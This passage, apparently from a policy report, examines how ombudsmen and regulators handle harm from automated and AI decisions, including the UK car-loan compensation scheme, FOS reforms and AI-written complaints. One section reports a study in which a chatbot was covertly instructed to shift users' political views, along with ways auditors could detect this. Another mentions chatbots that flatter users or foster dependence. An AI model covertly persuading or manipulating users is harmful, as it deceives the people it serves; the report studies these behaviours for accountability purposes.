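The FCA's response to complaints about car loans shows what it can do when a practice harms many customers. Lenders paid dealers commission for arranging loans, and some let the dealer raise a customer's interest rate to earn more. Many buyers did not know this. In 2024/25, 73,328 of the Service's cases, almost a quarter, were complaints about this practice. According to King & Spalding (2026), the FCA had paused lenders' handling of these complaints from 11 January 2024 so that it could find a general solution.

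In March 2026 the FCA set up a compensation scheme for loans made between 2007 and 2024. The FCA (2026) estimates that 12.1 million agreements qualify, at an average of about £830 each, and that lenders will pay £7.5 billion if three-quarters of those eligible claim. A formula replaces individual judgement in most cases. For loans made since April 2014, it assumes a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower, so a customer who paid 10% should have paid 8.3%. If the difference came to £400 over the loan and the dealer's commission was £1,000, the customer gets the average of the two, £700, plus interest. Customers who disagree with their lender's answer can go to the ombudsman, who checks whether the lender followed the scheme's rules.

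The FCA says that handling the complaints through the ombudsman or the courts would cost lenders over £6 billion more than its own scheme, though this estimate supports the FCA's case for that scheme. Even if only one in ten of the 12.1 million agreements reached the Service, it would have 1.2 million cases, more than five times its 2025/26 intake. Resolving them would cost about £1.4 billion at last year's average cost per case.

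But the scheme has not yet made any lender pay. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged it. Between them, they argue that it is too kind to consumers and too kind to lenders, according to commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analysis. The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July. It will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to Wraight (2026), in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*. If the challengers win, lenders may have to answer complaints one at a time within eight weeks, and consumers could then go to the ombudsman, as the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* explains. The Service is already planning for this possibility.

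In November the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind the 17% figure. It expects a correction to change payments by less than £10 on average, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). A compensation formula, like a benefits formula, can repeat one mistake across millions of people, though the regulator found this one before the money went out.

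If a credit model wrongly marked down a whole group of applicants, a scheme like this would do far more for them than a series of £500 awards, but it would be harder to design than the one for car loans. The FCA could define which car loan customers had lost out because each agreement had a commission that lenders or brokers could look up. A faulty credit model would leave a list of refused applicants, and someone would have to work out which of them it should have accepted.

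### The reforms of 2026

Firms complained that the Service was behaving like a second regulator. The minister in charge of the government's bill argued in the House of Lords that, in a minority of cases, the ombudsmen's decisions in effect set minimum standards for the industry (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*). A firm could follow the FCA's rules and still lose because an ombudsman thought the result unfair, and then face the same finding in thousands of similar complaints. Firms told the government that this uncertainty discouraged investment.

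The government confirmed its plans to reform the Financial Ombudsman Service on 16 March, and the bill was still before Parliament in August. According to the UK government's *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution*, an ombudsman will have to find that a firm acted fairly if it met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules. Where those rules are ambiguous, or a case may affect the whole industry, the Service will have to ask the FCA for its view. Customers will normally have no more than ten years to complain. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, points out that firms still have no formal right of appeal, which they had wanted.

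Lord Sikka objected that the new test would favour firms that "ticked the right boxes", whether or not they had treated the customer reasonably (debate on Parallel Parliament). Mr O's case suggests that this concern is justified. The ombudsman cited no FCA rule that NatWest had broken, relying instead on the data protection guidance and her own view that a bank should be able to account for its decisions. Under the new test, NatWest could argue that it had obeyed the FCA and must win. Whether that argument would succeed may depend on the Consumer Duty, a broad FCA rule that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. Osborne Clarke lists how the Duty relates to the new test among the unresolved questions.

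However, the duty to consult the FCA could help. Ombudsmen differ on whether a bank must explain a credit score to the Service, and a single answer from the regulator would apply to all banks and applicants. The duty would also give ombudsmen a way to pass questions like the HSBC customer's to the office that can deal with them.

### Five proposals for an AI or digital ombudsman

In 2018 the British think tank Doteveryone proposed an Office for Responsible Technology. Its paper of that name describes a body that would audit how technology companies handle complaints and mediate when that fails. Doteveryone wanted existing ombudsmen to take on digital problems first, with the financial ombudsman handling discriminatory mortgage algorithms, for example, and new ombudsmen filling the gaps. It also proposed that any remedy one person wins should be open to others with the same problem, which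 Mr O's award was not. Doteveryone closed in 2020, and the government did not create the office. The Financial Ombudsman Service hears complaints about mortgage algorithms anyway, under its ordinary powers.

A 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an ombudsman who would settle disputes about AI and keep a public record of incidents, so that developers and deployers could learn from each other's mistakes. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* reports that the researchers also wanted campaigners and academics to be able to bring cases, because such groups had discovered most of the known harms. Offlimits and Global Witness have since provided good evidence for that part of the argument. There is no public sign that an American government has appointed such an ombudsman.

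In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, recommended that the British government explore the case for an AI ombudsman, but Britain still does not have one.

In Australia, the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, Cynthia Gebert, asked the government to turn her office into a Communications Ombudsman that could handle complaints about digital platforms. Her office has no authority over platforms, yet it received 1,537 enquiries about them between January 2023 and August 2025, according to Information Age. About a third concerned lost access to accounts, another third fees and charges, and a quarter faulty products. The total is only about 50 a month, but these people contacted an office that could not help them, so it is a poor guide to how many would contact one that could. Most of the enquiries may not have involved AI, though some of the account bans perhaps did. The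 government does not appear to have expanded her authority so far.

The most recent proposal came in March 2026, when Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, asked the digital ministry to create a commissioner to hear complaints about decisions made with AI, according to www1.ru. The commissioner would also study errors and help settle disputes before they reached court. The ministry has not publicly taken up the idea.

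### What finance has that AI deployers lack

The Financial Ombudsman Service depends on licensing and record-keeping. Financial firms need a licence, so there is a register of them, and a licensed firm cannot refuse the ombudsman's jurisdiction or the levy. Firms also usually keep a record of each decision about a customer. As some of the cases above show, these arrangements are only partly in place for organisations that deploy AI in other fields.

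| Deployer | Register | Levy | Records of decisions | Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank scoring credit | Yes | Yes | Yes, though NatWest had no reason on file | Yes, binding |
| UK council screening job applicants | Not needed, since councils are public bodies | Taxes can pay | A score for each applicant | Yes, but recruitment is excluded |
| Private employer using the same software | No | No | Often held by the software's supplier | No |
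| X, using Grok | No, though Ofcom regulates X | No | Public posts, but no reliable count for Grok's own app | No |
| Clearview AI in Canada | No | No | Known only to the company | A federal commissioner who can recommend |

One reply is that legislators can create what is missing. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers to register high-risk systems and build automatic logging into them, although the register will mostly list products, not the firms that use them. A levy is less essential than it seems, because a complainant can name the deployer and the ombudsman could charge it a case fee. It is harder to make a firm pay when it has no licence to lose. A court could enforce the fee and the award against a UK employer, but Clearview's record in Canada suggests that a foreign company might ignore both.

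Doteveryone's approach of extending existing ombudsmen sector by sector avoids most of these problems. The Financial Ombudsman Service set a recent precedent when it began taking complaints about "buy now, pay later" credit in July 2026, which required no new institution. An ombudsman who already knows lending is also better placed than a general AI office to judge a lending algorithm. The same approach could work in telecoms and energy.

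The approach works less well for firms that no sector regulator covers. Harris warns that people who take bad financial advice from an unregulated AI platform are unlikely to get help from the Financial Ombudsman Service. The same advice from a licensed adviser would be covered. Employers are a bigger gap. Ruth, the invented job applicant, could not go to a consumer ombudsman because she had bought nothing. But the Service hears complaints from people denied loans, and lawmakers could similarly let an employment ombudsman hear from people denied jobs. This would require a new office with the power to demand records from both the employer and the software's supplier.

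## Compliance, penalties and complaint volumes across whole institutions

Robodebt, Clearview and the Dutch benefits scandal are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often ombudsmen and enforcers succeed. Figures for whole offices also cover ordinary cases, most of which never reach a newspaper. However, offices count different things, and almost none separate complaints about AI from the rest.

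### How often authorities follow an ombudsman

English councils complied with their ombudsman's recommendations in 99.9% of cases in 2025–26, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026) reports that EU institutions replied positively to 70 of the 97 proposals the office made in cases it closed in 2024, or 72%, down from 82% a year earlier. In cases the office considered to be of public importance, the rate fell from 83% to 67%.

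Compliance rates cover only the cases in which an ombudsman proposed something, and few complaints get that far. Within those cases, even the lower figure looks respectable for an office that cannot force anyone to act. The table combines figures from Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services* (2026), the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's (SPSO's) *2025-26 Complaints statistics* and the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

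| Office and year | Complaints dealt with | Investigations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| English councils, 2025–26 | 22,006 | 4,335 | 3,707 upheld |
| Scottish public services, 2025–26 | 6,075 | 163 | 81% upheld fully or partly |
| EU institutions, 2025 | 3,490 | 480 opened | Of 405 closed, 255 settled or solved at least in part; 17 ended in a finding of maladministration |

The offices define an investigation differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. In England, the ombudsman upholds about one complaint in six. Many of the others were premature, outside the office's powers or already settled by the council, and some were unfounded. If the office screens out a good complaint by mistake, the compliance rate does not fall.

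The compliance rate also depends on what the ombudsman asks for. Typical remedies in England are apologies, refunded fees and new assessments of what someone is entitled to (Local Government Lawyer), which a council has little reason to refuse. The Australian department behind Robodebt had a compliance rate of 100%. The companies behind Grok accepted four of the Canadian privacy commissioner's five recommendations but refused to switch off the tool that made the images. That would count as 80% compliance, a higher rate than that of the EU's institutions.

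The European figures show the same pattern within one office. Institutions accepted 89% of the office's "solution proposals", which it makes before any finding of maladministration, and 78% of its suggestions for improvement. The office gives no percentage for formal recommendations, which follow a finding of maladministration, but calls the response to them "disappointing". Since the other two rates are above the overall 72%, the rate for recommendations must be below it. If 20 or fewer of the 97 proposals were recommendations, institutions accepted at most about half of those recommendations. The lower rate is partly a selection effect, because a case reaches a recommendation only when gentler methods have failed.

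In one of these refusals, the European Commission denied a journalist access to X's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, the kind of report in which Vergnolle later found no mention of Grok. It relied on a general presumption that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an ongoing investigation. X then published a redacted version. The ombudsman found that the Commission should have examined the document itself and recommended that it do so, with the aim of releasing as much as possible. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, and in May 2026 she closed the case with her finding unchanged, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The inquiry lasted about 20 months.

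Delay is easy to miss in compliance figures too. English councils carried out more than 750 agreed actions late in 2025–26. Two years earlier, the ombudsman reported 99.5% compliance in a review that also found more than one in five remedies were late (Local Government Lawyer's *More than one in five remedies recommended by Ombudsman being implemented*). The ombudsman attributed the delays to councils' lack of money, which is probably right, but they still leave people waiting for remedies such as a new benefits decision.

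### The state pension refusal

Compliance rates count an apology to one resident the same as compensation for millions of people. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman failed to secure compensation on that scale in a case about the state pension age, which Parliament decided in 1995 to raise from 60 for women. The ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had begun writing to the women affected 28 months later than it should have. They had lost the chance to plan differently, but had suffered no direct financial loss. He said that £1,000 to £2,950 would be right for the six women whose complaints he had examined, and that the department should also compensate others who had suffered injustice. He doubted that it would agree, so he asked Parliament to step in.

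The government refused in December 2024. After campaigners went to court, it agreed to reconsider, because officials had not shown ministers a 2007 study of how people responded to unsolicited pension forecasts. In January 2026 it refused again. In *Government's new decision* (2026), the UK Government accepts the finding of maladministration and apologises for the delay, but rejects the ombudsman's reasoning about the harm. It argues that most of the women knew the pension age was changing and that many would not have read or remembered an earlier letter. It also says that it would be impractical to assess, 20 years later, what each woman knew, and that a flat payment would go to many who had lost nothing.

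This argument has some merit. The ombudsman accepted that some women already knew and that others could not have changed their plans. The total cost, which the government had put at up to £10.5 billion, also helps to explain why it fought this case when authorities accept most others. But the government also refused to pay the six women, on the ground that there would be no scheme for the rest. It could not easily argue that six payments were impractical, since the ombudsman had already investigated each woman's case.

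When an AI system deprives many people of a chance rather than money, the government or company responsible can reply that they might have lost out anyway. Ruth, the invented job applicant, might not have got the job, and the bank might have refused Mr O's mortgage increase even if a person had made the decision. An ombudsman can say that people deserve compensation for a lost chance, but the larger the group, the more the government or company saves by disagreeing.

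### Ombudsman reports and court judgments

In *Coercion, Cooperation and Control*, Hertogh (2001) compared how the Dutch ombudsman and administrative courts influenced policy. He tentatively concluded that the ombudsman's reports were more likely than the courts' binding judgments to bring lasting improvements in how agencies worked.

An ombudsman can look at how an agency behaves generally and criticise conduct that is legal, whereas a court decides whether one decision was lawful, and an agency that loses can sometimes make the same decision again with better reasons. For example, after thieves broke a car's window in Amsterdam, the police towed the car away and charged the owner about €200. A court allowed this, but the Dutch ombudsman thought the police should first have tried to phone the owner. In the early 2000s, Dutch authorities followed the ombudsman in almost 90% of cases.

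On the other hand, the ombudsman's reports from 2001 and 2002 seldom set out a general rule that other agencies could apply. Hertogh's comparison is also 25 years old and doesn't fit the later scandals well. In both the Dutch benefits case and Robodebt, the agency accepted most of the ombudsman's report, but the harmful practice ended only after a court case. Hertogh's finding probably holds for agencies that are willing to learn, but it is little help with an agency that has a budget target or a minister's reputation to defend.

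### How often a data protection complaint leads to a fine

Enforcers, by contrast, have strong powers but rarely use them on behalf of a particular complainant. Davies reports in *The ICO is swamped* that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) receives more than 42,000 data protection complaints a year. The ICO usually imposes only a handful of fines a year for breaches of general data protection law, fewer than one for every thousand complaints. Even that ratio overstates how often complaints lead to fines, because several of the ICO's largest recent fines followed cyberattacks or leaks rather than individual complaints.

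Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settle what a complainant can demand. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. Two people whose remaining debts had been written off wanted SCHUFA to delete its record of their insolvency. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected their complaints and argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a judge could check only that the office had looked into it and replied. The Court disagreed and ruled that national courts must be able to review the whole decision, including whether it was correct.

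On the same day, the Court decided another case about SCHUFA, which began when a lender refused someone a loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, received only a general answer, and complained to the same commissioner without success. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision, subject to the special rules on such decisions, if the lender relies heavily on the score. The question reached the Court only because the applicant could sue the commissioner for rejecting the complaint.

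The second ruling on complaints, *Land Hessen*, came in September 2024. An employee of a savings bank had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not kept the data or passed it on. The customer wanted the Hesse commissioner to fine the bank. The Court said that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine, or use any other corrective power, unless this is necessary to remedy the breach and ensure the law is respected. It may not be necessary when the company has already stopped the breach and taken steps to prevent another.

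A complainant in the EU can make an authority defend its decision before a judge, but cannot make it impose a fine. A British complainant gets less, because the Court of Appeal in London held in 2023 that the ICO may close a complaint without deciding whether anyone broke the law. Court review in the EU is also fuller than the review an ombudsman's decision usually gets, though it too is of little use without a lawyer.

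### Reprimands in place of fines

The ICO has tried something close to an ombudsman's approach with the public sector. In June 2022 it began a two-year trial of mostly issuing public bodies with reprimands, which set out a breach and recommend improvements but are not binding. It would fine public bodies only in the worst cases, and would reduce those fines. As with the Dutch tax authority's fines, the money would otherwise have come out of public services. When the police in Northern Ireland accidentally published details of their entire workforce in 2023, the ICO fined them £750,000. Without the new approach, the fine would have been £5.6 million.

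In December 2024 the ICO reviewed the trial and decided to continue it. Government departments told it that published reprimands made senior managers worry about their organisation's reputation and had led to improvements. Smaller public bodies often knew little about the policy, which limits how much the threat of a published reprimand can influence them.

The trial is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because the ICO applied the policy to the whole public sector at once and left no comparable group of public bodies still facing full fines. The ICO also relied heavily on the opinions of organisations that the policy had spared from paying.

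Two facial recognition cases from 2024 are closer to being comparable. Chelmer Valley High School in Essex used the technology to take canteen payments from pupils without first assessing the risks, and treated parents' silence as consent. The ICO reprimanded the school. Serco Leisure, a private company, scanned the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 employees to record attendance. The ICO issued an order giving it three months to stop and to destroy the data it had no legal duty to keep.

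The school had already carried out the missing assessment by the time of the reprimand, while Serco was defending a system it still used. The lighter response therefore went to the organisation that needed less pushing, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have advised. For the same reason, the difference in results is weak evidence about the two sanctions. The ICO can also issue binding orders to public bodies, and an order to stop using a system takes no money from schools or hospitals. For a harmful AI tool in a council or a benefits office, such an order seems a better alternative to a fine than a reprimand does.

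### Do inspections and publicity change behaviour?

Workplace safety provides better evidence on deterrence. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors visit dangerous workplaces, often just after an accident. If the accident was bad luck, injuries may fall afterwards anyway, and a plain before-and-after comparison would overstate the inspection's effect.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied workplaces in high-hazard industries, where California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. They matched 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 that it could have picked but did not. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. The researchers found no sign that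 inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

Random selection suits AI because it does not depend on complaints. In New York, drawing names at random from all large employers would have reached those that had published no audit of their hiring software. But California's programme would be harder to run for AI, because a factory inspector can see an unguarded machine, while an inspector of hiring software needs the applicants' data and someone able to analyse it. It would also be harder to evaluate. The researchers in California could measure success because injured workers file compensation claims. Rejected applicants leave no similar record, so an AI regulator could run the same programme for ten years without learning whether it worked.

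In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how publicity affects workplace safety violations. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers just above and just below the cut-off had committed similar violations and received similar penalties, but only those above it got a press release. Johnson compared later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of these employers. Inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces near an employer that had got a press release than at those near an employer just below the cut-off. Johnson calculates that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release.

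This is encouraging for ombudsmen, whose main sanction is a published report. It shows that publicity added a great deal to the effect of a penalty, but not that publicity works alone, because employers on both sides of the line had been penalised and everyone nearby knew that the agency could penalise them too.

Johnson's explanation also limits how far the effect applies to AI. Employers seem to have feared their own workers, who could read about a dangerous plant nearby and then demand improvements or leave. A deployer of AI faces similar pressure when the people affected are its employees, as at Serco, or customers who can go elsewhere, as at Rite Aid. Job applicants who don't know which software rejected them can't put pressure on anyone. The nearest equivalent to a neighbouring factory might be another client of the same software supplier, so a press release about hiring software would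 do more good if it named the supplier and the product.

### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) has the widest count of what happens after AI incidents. It covers 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public repository that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. Three researchers worked out categories of response by hand, and a language model sorted the incidents into them. In a check against human labels for 200 incidents, the model identified the type of response correctly 87% of the time and the party responsible 79% of the time, so small differences in the figures mean little.

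| What happened after the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The party responsible made a public statement | 541 | 51.0% |
| Somebody investigated | 357 | 33.7% |
| A regulator or other government body investigated | 220 | 20.8% |
| Somebody started a legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| A penalty, prosecution, ban or dismissal followed | 114 | 10.8% |
| The system's design changed | 112 | 10.6% |
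| The people harmed received money or something similar | 65 | 6.1% |
| The product or feature was withdrawn for good | 47 | 4.4% |

About a third of the incidents led to an investigation, and a fifth to one by a public authority. Journalists or the companies themselves carried out most of the other investigations. Public authorities imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. If all 101 followed an official investigation, almost half of official investigations ended in a sanction. That share is far higher than the ICO's ratio of fines to complaints, which suggests that the important decision at an enforcer is whether to open a case.

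Victims received compensation about half as often as wrongdoers received penalties. Companies provided the compensation in 53 of the 65 cases, sometimes under a court order or settlement and sometimes without one. Companies also made 109 of the 112 design changes. The coding records who acted but not why, so some of these changes may have been responses to regulators.

Every rate in the table is probably too high for AI harm in general, because incidents need publicity to enter the repository and publicity attracts regulators. Other errors push the rates down, because quiet refunds and internal fixes seldom make the news and some of the later incidents were still in court when the researchers counted them.

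### Complaints written by AI

These rates describe offices that were more or less coping with the number of complaints they received. That number is now rising fast. The European Ombudsman handled 54% more new complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and thinks part of the increase comes from people who learned of the office from an AI tool.

Some of this is good news, because people who would once have given up are now reaching the office. Complaints within its remit rose by 42%, from 875 to 1,241, and it opened 19% more inquiries. In the terms of Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, a chatbot can help people name an injury and blame somebody for it, as well as write the letter. But chatbots also send people to the wrong place. Complaints outside the remit rose by 62% to 2,249, and inadmissible ones by 86%. Many complainants had not gone to the institution concerned first, and often that institution was not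 responsible for the problem.

The office still closed its inquiries in 150 days on average, faster than the year before. The strain affected its fast-track procedure for people refused documents, where it met its target of 40 working days in only 29% of cases. In October 2025 it stopped accepting complaints by email and sent people to an online form that explains what it can do. The share of complaints outside its remit then dropped from about 67% to 47%.

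Other offices describe the same problem with fewer numbers. New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, says his investigators see more complaints that appear to be AI-generated, many of them unfocused and slow to deal with (Office of the Ombudsman, *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*, 2026). British public bodies have described an "AI clog" of longer and more numerous complaints (TechRadar, *Everyone's got a free lawyer*). Complaints about English councils rose by 33% in 2025–26, to 27,625, after a 16% rise the year before. Their ombudsman blames a growing gap between what residents expect and what councils provide, and does not mention AI. Both AI and this gap may be contributing, but a count of complaints can't separate their effects.

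The largest reported increase is in the United States. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and attributes this to ordinary people using AI. The article gives no starting year, so the figure is hard to interpret. The Bureau's annual reports show more than three million complaints in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023, so complaints were already rising steeply before the latest AI models arrived. Most of those complaints concerned credit reports, which firms dispute in bulk for paying clients, with or without AI.

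A rise in complaints causes different problems for an ombudsman and an enforcer. An ombudsman owes each complainant an answer, so more complaints mean longer waits for everybody. An enforcer can leave complaints unanswered more easily, but it uses them to decide where to look, and that becomes harder when chatbots affect how many complaints arrive and how they are worded. A hundred similar letters about one lender used to be a strong sign of trouble. Now they might come from a hundred unhappy borrowers, or from a few people with the same grievance and a free tool that writes letters.

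The ICO has both problems, because it must deal with complaints individually and also decide whom to investigate. It expected 55,000 complaints in 2026 and, having admitted to long waits and inconsistent results, has consulted on changing how it handles them. Davies asks whether Britain should have a separate Data Protection Ombudsman to handle complaints instead. That would free the ICO to enforce the law, and if the ombudsman could charge companies a fee for each case, as the Financial Ombudsman Service does, its income would grow with its workload. But it would also separate the complaints from the people who decide which companies to investigate. That can cause problems, as it did for the customer who asked the Financial Ombudsman Service to consider automated lending as a whole.

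## Harms that nobody complains about

Ombudsmen and enforcers receive more complaints than they can easily handle, but some harms from AI may spread widely without producing any. An ombudsman usually needs a person who feels wronged, and an enforcer usually needs a complaint, a tip-off or a news story, so neither is likely to act on a harm that nobody notices.

### Two complaints from 2,000 people

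Suppose 100,000 people apply to employers that all use the same screening software. The software wrongly rejects 12% of them, while human recruiters would have wrongly rejected 10%, so 2,000 more people lose a fair chance. If one in 100 of those 2,000 suspects the software, and one in ten of those who suspect it complains, there will be two complaints. I invented these rates, but New York City also recorded two complaints in the first two years of its hiring law.

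Two is only the average. On these odds, there is about a one-in-seven chance that none of the 2,000 complains.

Some of the people the software rightly rejected will complain too, because they can't tell that the decision was right. If all 80,000 rejected people complain at the same rate, 80 complaints will arrive, 12 of them well founded. Software as accurate as the recruiters would also have rejected 80,000 people and drawn 80 complaints, ten of them well founded. An office that only counted complaints couldn't tell the two programs apart.

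An inspector with access to the applications could find the difference with fairly little work. Reviewers who re-read about 1,900 randomly chosen applications would have roughly a four-in-five chance of showing that the error rate was above 10%. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about eight weeks. A real inspection would be harder, because the reviewers would have to agree on who deserved to get through and someone would need a reliable figure for human error, but it wouldn't depend on what any applicant knew or suspected.

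### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) sorts harms from AI by whose interest suffers. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software suffers individual harm. If the software marks applicants down for career gaps, carers suffer collective harm, the sum of what each of them loses, even if they don't know one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest everyone shares, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people who never applied for a job.

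Ombudsmen mostly deal with individual harm. An enforcer can also deal with collective harm, as Britain's financial regulator is trying to do for millions of car loan customers. Societal harm is difficult for both, because it often appears years later and may come from many organisations that each contribute a little.

Smuha describes three reasons why people don't challenge harmful systems. Some don't notice the harm or can't prove what caused it (the "knowledge gap problem"), like Ruth, the invented applicant whom a council's software rejected. Others notice it but think it too small to be worth challenging (the "threshold problem"), as someone who misses one job advert on Facebook might, even if they found out. Others accept the practice because they get something they want from it (the "egocentrism problem"), which also makes it harder for anyone else to object on their behalf.

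Cheaper and simpler complaint procedures help only with the threshold problem.

Some of these harms may break no law. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules mainly address technical risks, illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals. Effects that build up through repetition and scale fit none of these categories and can arise even when every system involved is lawful. An enforcer can do little in such cases. Ombudsmen can criticise lawful conduct, but most can't investigate the private companies that run the largest AI systems.

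Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies because a pollution agency can act before anyone gets sick. She recommends assessing the impact of AI systems in advance, with public comment, and having an independent agency monitor their effects. She would also let anyone request information about public AI systems and challenge unlawful decisions about them, even if they had not been harmed. She concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, which would make an agency's monitoring seriously difficult.

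### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could use it to shift its users' political opinions a little at a time. Crude attempts are usually easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the press soon reported it. Subtler attempts are a better test of an ombudsman and an enforcer.

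For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against the participant's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific payment by about one percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The effect on a broader scale of three questions was small but statistically significant. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change other participants' minds moved support by 21 points.

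The covert version had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were not more persuaded.

So the danger looks smaller than many people feared, at least for this method. But participants knew they were in a study, which may have put them on guard. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept restrained, and did not train it to persuade.

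Even so, an effect of this size could matter in a close election. If a chatbot had 10 million users and the one-point estimate were right, it would change the answers of about 100,000 people, none of whom could show that it had changed theirs. A changed opinion also isn't obviously an injury, so an ombudsman would have no complainant with a loss to put right. An enforcer would have to find a law that covered the conduct, and the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

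On average, users of the covert version rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than other participants rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. People who feel like this may switch to another chatbot, which puts some pressure on the company, but they are unlikely to write to a regulator.

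Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for a shift in the answers. This is a strong reason to test chatbots regularly. The auditors would need to imitate real users, because the chatbot's argument in the experiment depended on what each person already believed, and an auditor with a blank account might see nothing unusual.

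### Dependence on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. Someone who depends on one is unlikely to complain about it because, from their point of view, the product is working. This is a clear example of Smuha's egocentrism problem. The user may also be a lonely teenager who has told nobody about the chatbot, so nobody else knows to complain.

Complaints have therefore come mostly from relatives, and often only after the user had died. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 parents in California sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's suicide.

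American authorities then moved fairly quickly. In August 2025 the attorney general of Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental health support. A week later 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. In September the FTC demanded information from seven companies. Another large group of attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

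The FTC's demand shows one way to act when no victim has come forward. The agency used its power to study an industry, which requires neither a complaint nor a suspected breach. However, such a study may end in a report with no remedy.

Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before Kentucky sued. No ombudsman was visibly involved, but the company was under pressure from the families' lawsuits, the attorneys general and the prospect of new laws, so no single authority can take credit for the change.

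These actions mostly concern children, or users in crisis. An adult who gradually gives up friends for a chatbot has no obvious place to complain and may not want to. California passed a law in October 2025 that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. These reports will give the state data that does not depend on complaints, but they won't cover dependence that never leads to a crisis referral.

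### Investigating without a complainant

Own-initiative investigations are the most obvious way to address harms that nobody complains about, but their record so far is mixed. Canada's privacy commissioners opened their own cases on Clearview and Grok, and Australia's ombudsman did the same on Robodebt. The power let these offices act without a formal complainant, but none of them used it to discover a hidden harm, because journalists had already exposed the problem in all three cases.

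An office looking for hidden harm first needs to know where AI systems are in use. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and only 28 had independent oversight bodies for AI.

A register of AI systems is of limited use to people who are never told that a system has judged them. In the United States, federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI since December 2020. In 2024 the government also required agencies to notify people and let them opt out, but it removed both requirements in April 2025 and kept the inventories. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of 49 governance documents from 19 states, reports a similar imbalance in North Carolina. The state directs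 its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right. The paper warns that inventories and published plans may win public trust before anyone can challenge a decision.

The warning is fair, but such inventories are still worth having because an ombudsman or enforcer could use them to choose systems for random inspection, as California's safety agency does with workplaces.

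### Super-complaints to Ofcom

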